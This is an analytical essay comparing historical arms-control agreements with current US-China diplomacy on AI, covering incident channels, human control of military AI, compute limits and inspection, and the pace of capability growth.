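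Four agreements had both great-power rivalry and national limits, but no demilitarised area and little or no outside authority. They were the London naval treaties (which scored 0), the Anglo-German agreement (0), the INF Treaty (0.6) and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE; 0.4), which limited weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. Lippert treats this combination as a path to failure. Agreements about particular places did better, and those on the Spitsbergen islands, the Åland Islands and the Turkish straits are all still in force after 90 years or more.

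This may be discouraging for rivals who want to cap each other's forces, but it has little bearing on why they agree to do so. It could matter indirectly if leaders are less willing to make concessions for a treaty they expect to collapse. But Laird and Packard accepted the ABM Treaty partly because they did not expect it to last.

Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, also studied durability, using just over 40 negotiations between 1945 and 2010, including some that failed. Nelson found that broad agreements last longer, especially when they include confidence-building measures, and that the quickest way to reach an agreement is often to settle for modest, short-lived terms, with SALT I as one example. Including failures is an improvement, but a list of negotiations still leaves out rivals who never negotiated.

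### Definitions, imposed treaties and reversed causes

Nelson considered the CFE Treaty an enduring success, while Lippert, writing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, scored it 0.4. They may disagree partly because they wrote at different times. Other scores depend on judgement. Lippert gives full marks to the peace agreements that followed the Second World War, for example, while acknowledging that the Cold War largely negated them. With only 22 cases, changing two or three such scores could add or remove a supposed path to success. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and Ukraine had identical scores on all four conditions, but only the one on Ukraine failed.

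The databases count different things. Vaynman's has about 225 agreements since 1713 and Uppsala's has 128 since 1817, and the different starting dates are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Vaynman includes measures to reduce the danger of accidental war as well as limits on weapons. That is reasonable under Schelling and Halperin's definition, but a finding about all these agreements may not apply to the smaller number that made a government give up weapons. Vaynman's case studies include the Lahore Declaration of 1999, in which India and Pakistan promised to give notice of tests but did not limit their arsenals.

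Imposed treaties are a more serious problem. Bonin points out that before the 20th century victors dictated most arms control. Sparta made Athens pull down its walls, and Rome limited the armies of the peoples it conquered. Defeat tends to bring down governments, cause unrest, exhaust the public and empty the treasury, all shortly before the winner imposes limits. Germany in 1919 had all of these conditions. If a database includes many such cases, leadership change and unrest will appear to encourage agreement even if they have no effect on rivals who are free to refuse. A statistical control for recent war would help, but analysing imposed and negotiated agreements separately would be the clearest test.

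Sometimes a supposed cause of an agreement may be its effect. The Washington treaty gave Britain and the United States equal battleship fleets, so their parity in 1922 was largely a result of the agreement. Unrest can also be a sign of some other cause. In one of Vaynman's case studies, Egypt had food riots before it made peace with Israel in 1979. A heavy military budget might have contributed to both the riots and the treaty.

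Only five of Lippert's 22 agreements are suitable cases, meaning peacetime limits on the forces of rival powers. SALT I would also belong to this group. None of these five received the maximum score, and their average is 0.28. Twelve of the others ended wars, followed them or accompanied ceasefires. The remaining five concerned particular places or, in the case of a 1920 agreement between Finland and Russia, favoured one side.

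## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and which of the historical conditions hold

By early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to limit any AI system, civilian or military. In 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington says that in September 2026 the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Beijing's published accounts are vaguer and leave out some of these points.

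### Nuclear weapons and human control

President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. Neither government's policy depended on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and they negotiated only when and where to announce that position.

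That makes the declaration different from the Washington Naval Treaty, in which Britain and the United States each scrapped ships because the other did. It is also narrow, because both countries may still use AI to detect an attack or to advise the people who decide how to respond. A president could act on a machine's mistaken warning without violating the declaration.

### Two accounts of the same talks

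President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 for a summit with Xi Jinping. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. A Fudan University analysis (2026) nevertheless credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two sides had narrowed the subject to three specific risks, one of which was unexpected failures or loss of control.

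On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The Chinese side was less forthcoming. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the trade talks in some detail and added that the teams had also "held dialogues on AI-related issues".

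Trump received Xi in Washington four days later. The White House gave the American version of their agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the lines quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

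The White House also announced that both leaders would call AI "super intelligence". Researchers normally use that term for machines far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for AI in general. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake.

The Chinese version, published by the state news agency Xinhua in *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and does not mention an incident channel. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of a dialogue on "superintelligence", but Xinhua's report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

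| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", agreed by both leaders | "AI" |
| Dialogue | Newly established | The two sides "can continue" to talk |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits, and prevent misuse and abuse |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Not mentioned |
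| Testing of new models | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

The wording on risks and benefits is nearly identical in both accounts, which suggests that diplomats agreed on that phrase. The rest of each account may reflect what that government wanted its own public to hear. The only public description of the channel is American, but China's silence does not show that Bessent and the White House invented it.

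That description gives little detail. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had not defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had explained what the two governments would tell each other. A cyberattack by an AI agent, an accident with an autonomous weapon and a laboratory's loss of control over a new model might all qualify as incidents. A government would probably find the last of these the hardest to report, because doing so would reveal what its laboratories could do.

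### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The White House had promised another exchange by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the leaders' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November, but neither government is known to have announced a separate session of experts. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control.

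The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

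The first of these is much broader than the others. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but a rule about major operations would not. Bessent also did not explain what counts as involvement. An officer might have to approve each strike, or it might be enough for a general to order an attack and leave the rest to machines.

Beijing is not known to have publicly confirmed Bessent's account by early December. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report of the meeting, says Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent's rule would be consistent with that, but Xi's reported words do not mention armed forces, and Xinhua presents them as his own view, not as something Trump accepted. In 2024, by contrast,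 the U.S. and Chinese presidents both affirmed the same sentence.

A written promise to keep humans in charge of military operations would count as arms control because it would limit a military activity. No text has been published, and one side's finance minister is the only official known to have described the promise.

### Why Lonergan calls these steps confidence-building

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, the political scientist Lonergan (2026) concluded in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September measures were confidence-building measures, voluntary steps towards openness that might prevent an accidental escalation. She did not consider them arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they came with no means of enforcement or verification.

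This classification is right, mainly because a dialogue and an alert channel require neither government to give up anything it has or plans to build. They also lack verification, but so did the Biological Weapons Convention, which was still arms control because it banned a class of weapon. An arms control agreement can also leave the balance of power unchanged, as Hughes claimed his naval plan would when he described it as a freeze on existing strength.

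Bessent gave a similar purpose when he proposed the channel, saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important between the world's two leading AI powers. Some commentators have compared the channel to the hotline of 1963. Both are ways to talk during an emergency, but by 1963 Washington and Moscow had just been through the Cuban missile crisis and knew what they would have needed to say during it.

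The US government does not seem to see the dialogue as a step toward anything more restrictive. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

### Crisis: alarm without a near-disaster

No publicly known AI incident has frightened the US and Chinese governments as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity rather than to an accident.

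Smaller causes for alarm have not given the two countries a shared fear. Bessent complained in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, but he blamed China and his answer was that American laboratories should keep their lead. Armies have also used AI in recent fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, and Lonergan thinks this has made its military advantages more obvious. Success on the battlefield gives both the American and Chinese armed forces a reason to want more AI.

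### Parity: months behind or years behind

The gap between the two countries depends on the measure, as it did with missiles and warheads in 1972. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but the gap is wider in chips, which developers need in very large numbers to train and run models. Bessent said China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind".

The United States is trying to keep its lead over China in AI by restricting China's access to chips. The most advanced chip that China can buy under an American licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, this time on chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. American companies also have several times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones.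 China is therefore much closer to parity in the quality of its models than in the computing power needed to produce them.

Official statements about the gap need some caution because each government has reasons to exaggerate. Bessent gave his estimate while defending the chip restrictions. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build a complete set of chips and software of their own. That could be a sign of confidence as much as of weakness. Chinese commentators say the United States is losing its lead. Asia Times reported in July that they thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They cited the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world.

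The leaders speak as if the two countries had similar standing. Xi told Trump in September that both were "major countries in AI" and should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". The last phrase is probably a complaint about export controls. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Trump and Xi met in November.

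These all measure quantity or quality. Parity can also mean an equal ability to retaliate, which has no accepted equivalent in AI. Nobody has shown how much AI a country would need to deter a rival that had more.

### Spending: still an investment

Neither government treats AI as a burden it wants to escape. China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Nobody in either government is known to have argued publicly, as Admiral Kato did about battleships, that the country can't afford to keep competing.

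American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and expect to earn the money back. Most of it comes from the companies and their investors, so the spending puts little direct pressure on the federal budget. Japan's government, by contrast, had to pay for its battleships itself, and they produced nothing to sell. A fall in AI companies' share prices would hurt many investors, but it would not strain public finances in the same way unless the government had to step in.

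Chip restrictions make AI more expensive for China. But according to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. That gives China a reason to spend more, at least for now.

There is also no sign that military planners consider AI dispensable, as American officials considered biological weapons in 1969. Lonergan lists possible uses in gathering intelligence, recommending targets, commanding forces, steering driverless vehicles and doing routine office work. War exhaustion is not evident either. The United States has fought in the Middle East in 2026, but no public movement against AI weapons comparable to the reaction against armaments after 1918 has shaped these talks.

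### Leaders: the same two men for now

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the American constitution bars him from being elected again. The next presidential election is in November 2028. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, after midterm elections. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) links to those midterms in a headline about Trump's "humbling".

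China has no comparable fixed date for a change of leader. Xi's current term as head of the Communist Party ends at the party congress due in autumn 2027, and his term as president ends in March 2028. He could stay in both posts, because China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, the party post never had one, and he has no obvious successor.

The most recent change of leader did not speed up the talks on AI. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, to discuss the risks of AI. Trump returned to office in January 2025, but Reuters did not report plans for his administration's first official AI dialogue with China until July 2026. The steps that followed came from two leaders who had been dealing with each other for some time. Their Shenzhen meeting was their third of 2026, and they expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

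### What each government fears

Shared worry has the most evidence of any of the conditions, though the two governments worry about somewhat different things. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023, along with more than 20 other governments. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, either through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them.

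Chinese officials have since stated the fear of losing control plainly. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework that raised the possibility of future systems seeking power and trying to take control from humans. This went well beyond a 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes. That paper warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts, familiar worries from the nuclear age. Xi called for human control of AI at both of his meetings with Trump in autumn 2026.

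Chinese officials may mean more by "control" of AI than American officials do. Lonergan notes that China also considers AI a possible danger to the government and the Communist Party. A chatbot that spreads forbidden political opinions would therefore worry Chinese officials, but American officials would hardly call it a safety incident.

American politicians in both parties are concerned about AI. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to government tests for dangers including loss of control. The administration has also changed how it talks about AI. Bessent said in November that the dialogue with China should help keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Xinhua reported that Trump had told Xi in September that AI bears on the future of humanity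 and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

Trump is willing to talk about the danger but not to accept limits. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent sees no conflict between competing with China and keeping humans involved in military decisions. But he also regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so Washington's worry about AI is partly a worry about China having it.

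## What the record implies for the timing of AI agreements

People who want limits on advanced AI disagree about when governments might accept them. Some expect no agreement before a disaster. Some think China must first catch up with the United States, while others want a deal before armed forces come to depend on the technology. A more cautious group thinks nobody can predict when governments will be ready to agree, so draft texts and inspection methods should be prepared in advance. Sceptics reply that the comparison with arms control is a mistake. So far the United States and China have jointly affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons and agreed to hold talks on AI, but they have accepted no binding limits on it.

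### Waiting for a disaster

The test ban is the best evidence that governments act only after a scare. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union accepted almost the same text it had refused in August 1962. The crisis probably helped change its mind.

But the 1963 treaty banned only the tests that could be detected without inspectors. In the winter after the crisis, when fear should have been strongest, talks on a complete ban failed over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and the crisis did not bring the two governments close enough to agree.

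An AI disaster would probably speed up limits that were already drafted and easy to check. It would do less for rules on research, which leaves few traces visible to satellites. Without a draft, governments might react as they did to the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the anthrax letters of 2001, by spending more on their own weapons and defences. They might also disagree about what had happened. In October 1962 Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and knew who had put them in Cuba, but if AI agents shut down a power grid, governments might blame each other.

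Only one of the six agreements clearly owed its timing to a near-disaster, so governments do not have to wait for one. Waiting may also be more dangerous with AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments need to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control every use of it as well. Unlike the missiles Khrushchev shipped home from Cuba, a model cannot be reliably recalled once people have copied it.

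### Parity and the hope of a lasting lead

Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare any very large training run (the computation that produces a new model) in advance and let the other monitor it. He thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a large enough lead would bring a permanent advantage, the leader would have no reason to warn its rival. On this view, the lead each side expects to have later matters more than the lead it has now.

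The historical cases mostly support him. Germany saw no need to stop competing in 1899, and many American officials in 1946 expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. Japan accepted inferiority in 1921 because it expected to fall further behind, and the United States accepted a freeze on missiles after losing its lead in launchers. The test ban is a partial exception, since the United States signed while it was ahead, but the treaty suited it because it could go on testing underground.

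A deal doesn't require equality, as an invented example shows. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100, losing it is worth nothing, and the spending and danger of racing reduce each side's payoff by 20. If both governments think the United States has an 80% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 to the United States and 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to China. An agreement that divided the 100 in the ratio 70 to 30 would leave both better off, much as three naval powers of unequal strength agreed to a 5:5:3 ratio. If each government instead thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, the race seems worth 55 to each, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

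In the example, the deal fails because the two sides disagree about who is winning. Rough equality can make that disagreement worse, since it gives both of them grounds for hope. (The example also assumes that the rivals can divide the benefits. They could divide computing power by ratio, as they did battleships, but not a single decisive system.)

The present situation looks uncomfortably like the second version. American officials want to preserve their lead, while Chinese commentators say it is shrinking. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates the lead at about seven months. Confidence in winning can disappear quickly, as it did when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. If either government became less sure of winning, agreement would be easier, even if the two were still far from equal.

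### Agreeing before armies depend on it

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* for restraint before a technology takes a military form that is hard to restrict. They argue that restraint becomes harder once nuclear planners have adopted an AI system. In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies to Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers then published seven principles, including that people must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

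Delay can make a weapon harder to ban, as it did with multiple warheads. Nixon and Kissinger rejected a ban on them, and between 1970 and 1977 the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled. By then the Soviet Union had multiple warheads too, and SALT II could only cap them. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, limited missile defences before either country had built much, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. That early limit owed more to Congress's unwillingness to pay for the full American system than to foresight.

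The Baruch Plan is the strongest case against acting early. It was proposed less than a year after Hiroshima, and it failed partly because only one country had the bomb. When a technology is new, the leading country tends to be most hopeful of staying ahead, and nobody knows exactly what to limit.

Tefera and colleagues describe a window for limiting military AI, when the risks are visible but autonomous systems are not yet too embedded in military doctrine for any state to limit them safely. Their opening example suggests that the window is already closing for some uses. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. A Military Times investigation they cite attributed the strike to outdated data in Maven, an AI targeting system that the Pentagon uses. Governments could still keep AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons,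 though they can no longer keep it out of targeting altogether.

To act in time, Tefera and colleagues recommend the method that a group of states used from 2007 to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. The group agreed on its goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no state had a veto, and included campaigners. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war. Tefera and colleagues think the treaty has at least damaged the reputation of countries that use them. That effect may be useful for weapons that many armies own, but it would do little about the most advanced AI models, which come mainly from two countries that could both stay out.

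The principles from Pacific Grove are not binding either, although several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed the effort behind them. Formal diplomacy is moving more slowly. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft and still could not agree on a final document.

### Preparing for an opening

Most of the delay in the six cases came before the decisive concession. After it, the test ban took about one month to sign, the Washington treaty two, the INF Treaty nine, SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention twelve each, and the Chemical Weapons Convention twenty. The median is between ten and eleven months, compared with five years from first proposal to signature. Preparation can shorten only this last stage, between concession and signature, because it cannot make a government want a limit.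 Shortening it can still matter a great deal, because the leader who made the agreement possible may not stay in office. Kennedy, for example, was killed less than four months after the test ban was ready to sign.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) looked at attempts at arms control since ancient times and concluded that practical steps taken now can improve the chances of limits on military AI. Daley's example of such steps comes from nuclear testing. Over about twenty years, a body called the Group of Scientific Experts worked out and tried methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. That treaty has never entered into force, so early technical work does not guarantee that an agreement will take effect.

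Daley thinks work on AI has to go much faster. He suggests short rounds of tests, which might begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies would find out what a monitoring system can detect, how soon, and what other information it reveals. The speed of detection is critical because a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning.

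For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined confidential evidence at the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Daley wants inspections to work in roughly this way, with inspectors reporting on compliance without revealing the secrets they examined. But METR had the company's cooperation, and an inspector whom both Washington and Beijing would trust with such evidence is much harder to find.

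Better technology will not necessarily help, because AI tools that find violations in a country's data can also find more secrets in it. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. The preparations should therefore include rules on what inspectors may keep and how much doubt each side will tolerate, since disagreement over those questions defeated the complete test ban.

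### How far AI moves while diplomats talk

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would double 10 times during three years of negotiation, growing by a factor of 1,024. Over ten years, it would double 33.3 times, growing by a factor of about 11 billion.

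| Years from proposal to signature | Past agreement that took this long | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Washington Naval Treaty | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 3 | None of the six | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 4 | Test ban, Biological Weapons Convention | 13.3 | 10,000 times |
| 6 | INF Treaty | 20 | 1 million times |
| 8 | SALT I | 26.7 | 107 million times |
| 10 | None of the six | 33.3 | 11 billion times |

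Missiles changed much more slowly. The number of Soviet ICBMs doubled about three times between the end of 1964 and the end of 1972, which was enough to make Johnson's proposed freeze useless as a basis for SALT I.

The ten-year figure should not be taken literally. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 1,024 gives about 14 years of one person's full-time work, which is at least imaginable, but multiplying it by 11 billion gives almost 150 million years, and nobody could set or time a task that long.

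Even the three-year figure rests on an uncertain measure. METR (2026) cautioned in January that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself. It also estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at between 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% error would put growth over three years between about 550 and 2,200 times.

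A task 1,024 times as long also doesn't require 1,024 times the ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Real work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the horizons inferred from METR's trend were 33 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google.

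The trend could also speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research.

These figures suggest that some limits would stay relevant much longer than others. A rule that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons would mean the same in ten years, but a limit based on what a model can do, or on the computing power needed to make it, could be out of date before anyone signed it. Negotiators would need to agree on a way to revise such a limit as well as on the initial limit itself. The figures don't show that a treaty is impossible, or how dangerous AI will be when diplomats finish one.

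### What two current proposals would need in advance

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a complete agreement to prevent superintelligence. It would ban new training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

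Governments would have a great deal to do before they could enforce these rules:

- They would have to find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, informers and intelligence, and bring them under inspection.
- Engineers would need reliable ways to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one.
- Lawyers and scientists would have to define the research to prohibit, and inspectors would have to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.
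- The United States and China would have to set up the council that would govern the agreement.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept this. They propose starting with confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages, as past arms control often did.

Their limits would soon become too loose. They estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months while staying within the limit. After three years, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to less than one chip (16 ÷ 27) to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts research. That restriction is the hardest part to verify, so a hurried agreement after a disaster might well leave it out, as the test ban left out underground tests.

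Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit computing power, and examines how that agreement should end. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

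Above all, the parties to this proposal would need to agree in advance on why the limit exists. A government that fears losing control of AI would want different conditions from one that fears unemployment or a rival's army. Past treaties offer little guidance, because none of the eight that Finke surveyed specifies how to judge whether it has achieved its purpose. The five-year term at least gives the parties time to settle this after the limit is in place. But a fixed limit would not stop progress in the meantime. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, by the end of the term developers could do with the permitted computing power what would have taken 243 times as much at the start.

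Finke would also let a country withdraw at four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built. This would let members respond if an outsider started to catch up. Without such an outsider, Finke would omit the clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a poor precedent because it had an exit clause, with two years' notice, and Japan used it.

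### Whether arms control is the right comparison

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, think that better timing would not help. Arms control counts and caps weapons, but AI is a general capability. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would find nothing to count. They also think that China wants limits because it is behind, and would sign in order to slow the United States down and then cheat. They would rather preserve the American lead by denying China chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people. (By their own account, an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the essay that contains the argument about inspection.)

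People who favour limits accept some of this. Shaw and colleagues agree that AI is a poor fit for treaties on things that states can define and count. Kissinger and Allison, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, find it natural to look to history for lessons, but call AI unprecedented and in some ways more terrifying. Daley uses arms control as a guide to inspection but not to motives, because some nuclear agreements depended on both sides being vulnerable, which a lasting monopoly on advanced AI would end.

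Chemical weapons are a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are. Their ingredients also have ordinary commercial uses, yet negotiators wrote inspection rules for the chemical industry with the companies' help. But those companies no longer made poison gas, so they had no sales to lose, whereas a limit on advanced AI would restrict the main product of the companies that build it. The chemical convention is therefore evidence that inspectors can work in a civilian industry, but not that an industry would accept a cap on its own business.

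Whether limits help the country that is behind depends on their form. An equal ceiling below the leader's level helps it, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement would give up the American lead. A ratio can preserve a lead, as the 5:5:3 naval ratio did. Countries that are behind often dislike limits because they can preserve the leader's advantage, and China's refusal to negotiate about its nuclear arsenal is a current example.

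Dodge and Hochberg's case against inspection fits poorly with their own policy. They write that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, but they want strict controls on chips, including those already in circulation, and on cloud access to them. To enforce such controls, Washington would have to track much of the same hardware that a treaty would cover. Dodge and Hochberg are right that present controls leak, and they cite a review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken a treaty too, although Daley expects large training sites to be easier to find than scattered chips because the sites need so much power and equipment.

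Their essay also contains an argument for bargaining soon. They cite estimates that Western control over the key supplies for AI has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, the United States has more to trade now than it will have later, as Nixon did while Congress was still paying for part of Safeguard. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that the United States should trade its lead only for a promise the other side will keep, and that China won't keep any. The Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence for that view when a treaty has no inspectors, but weaker evidence against a deal like the INF Treaty, under which American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles.
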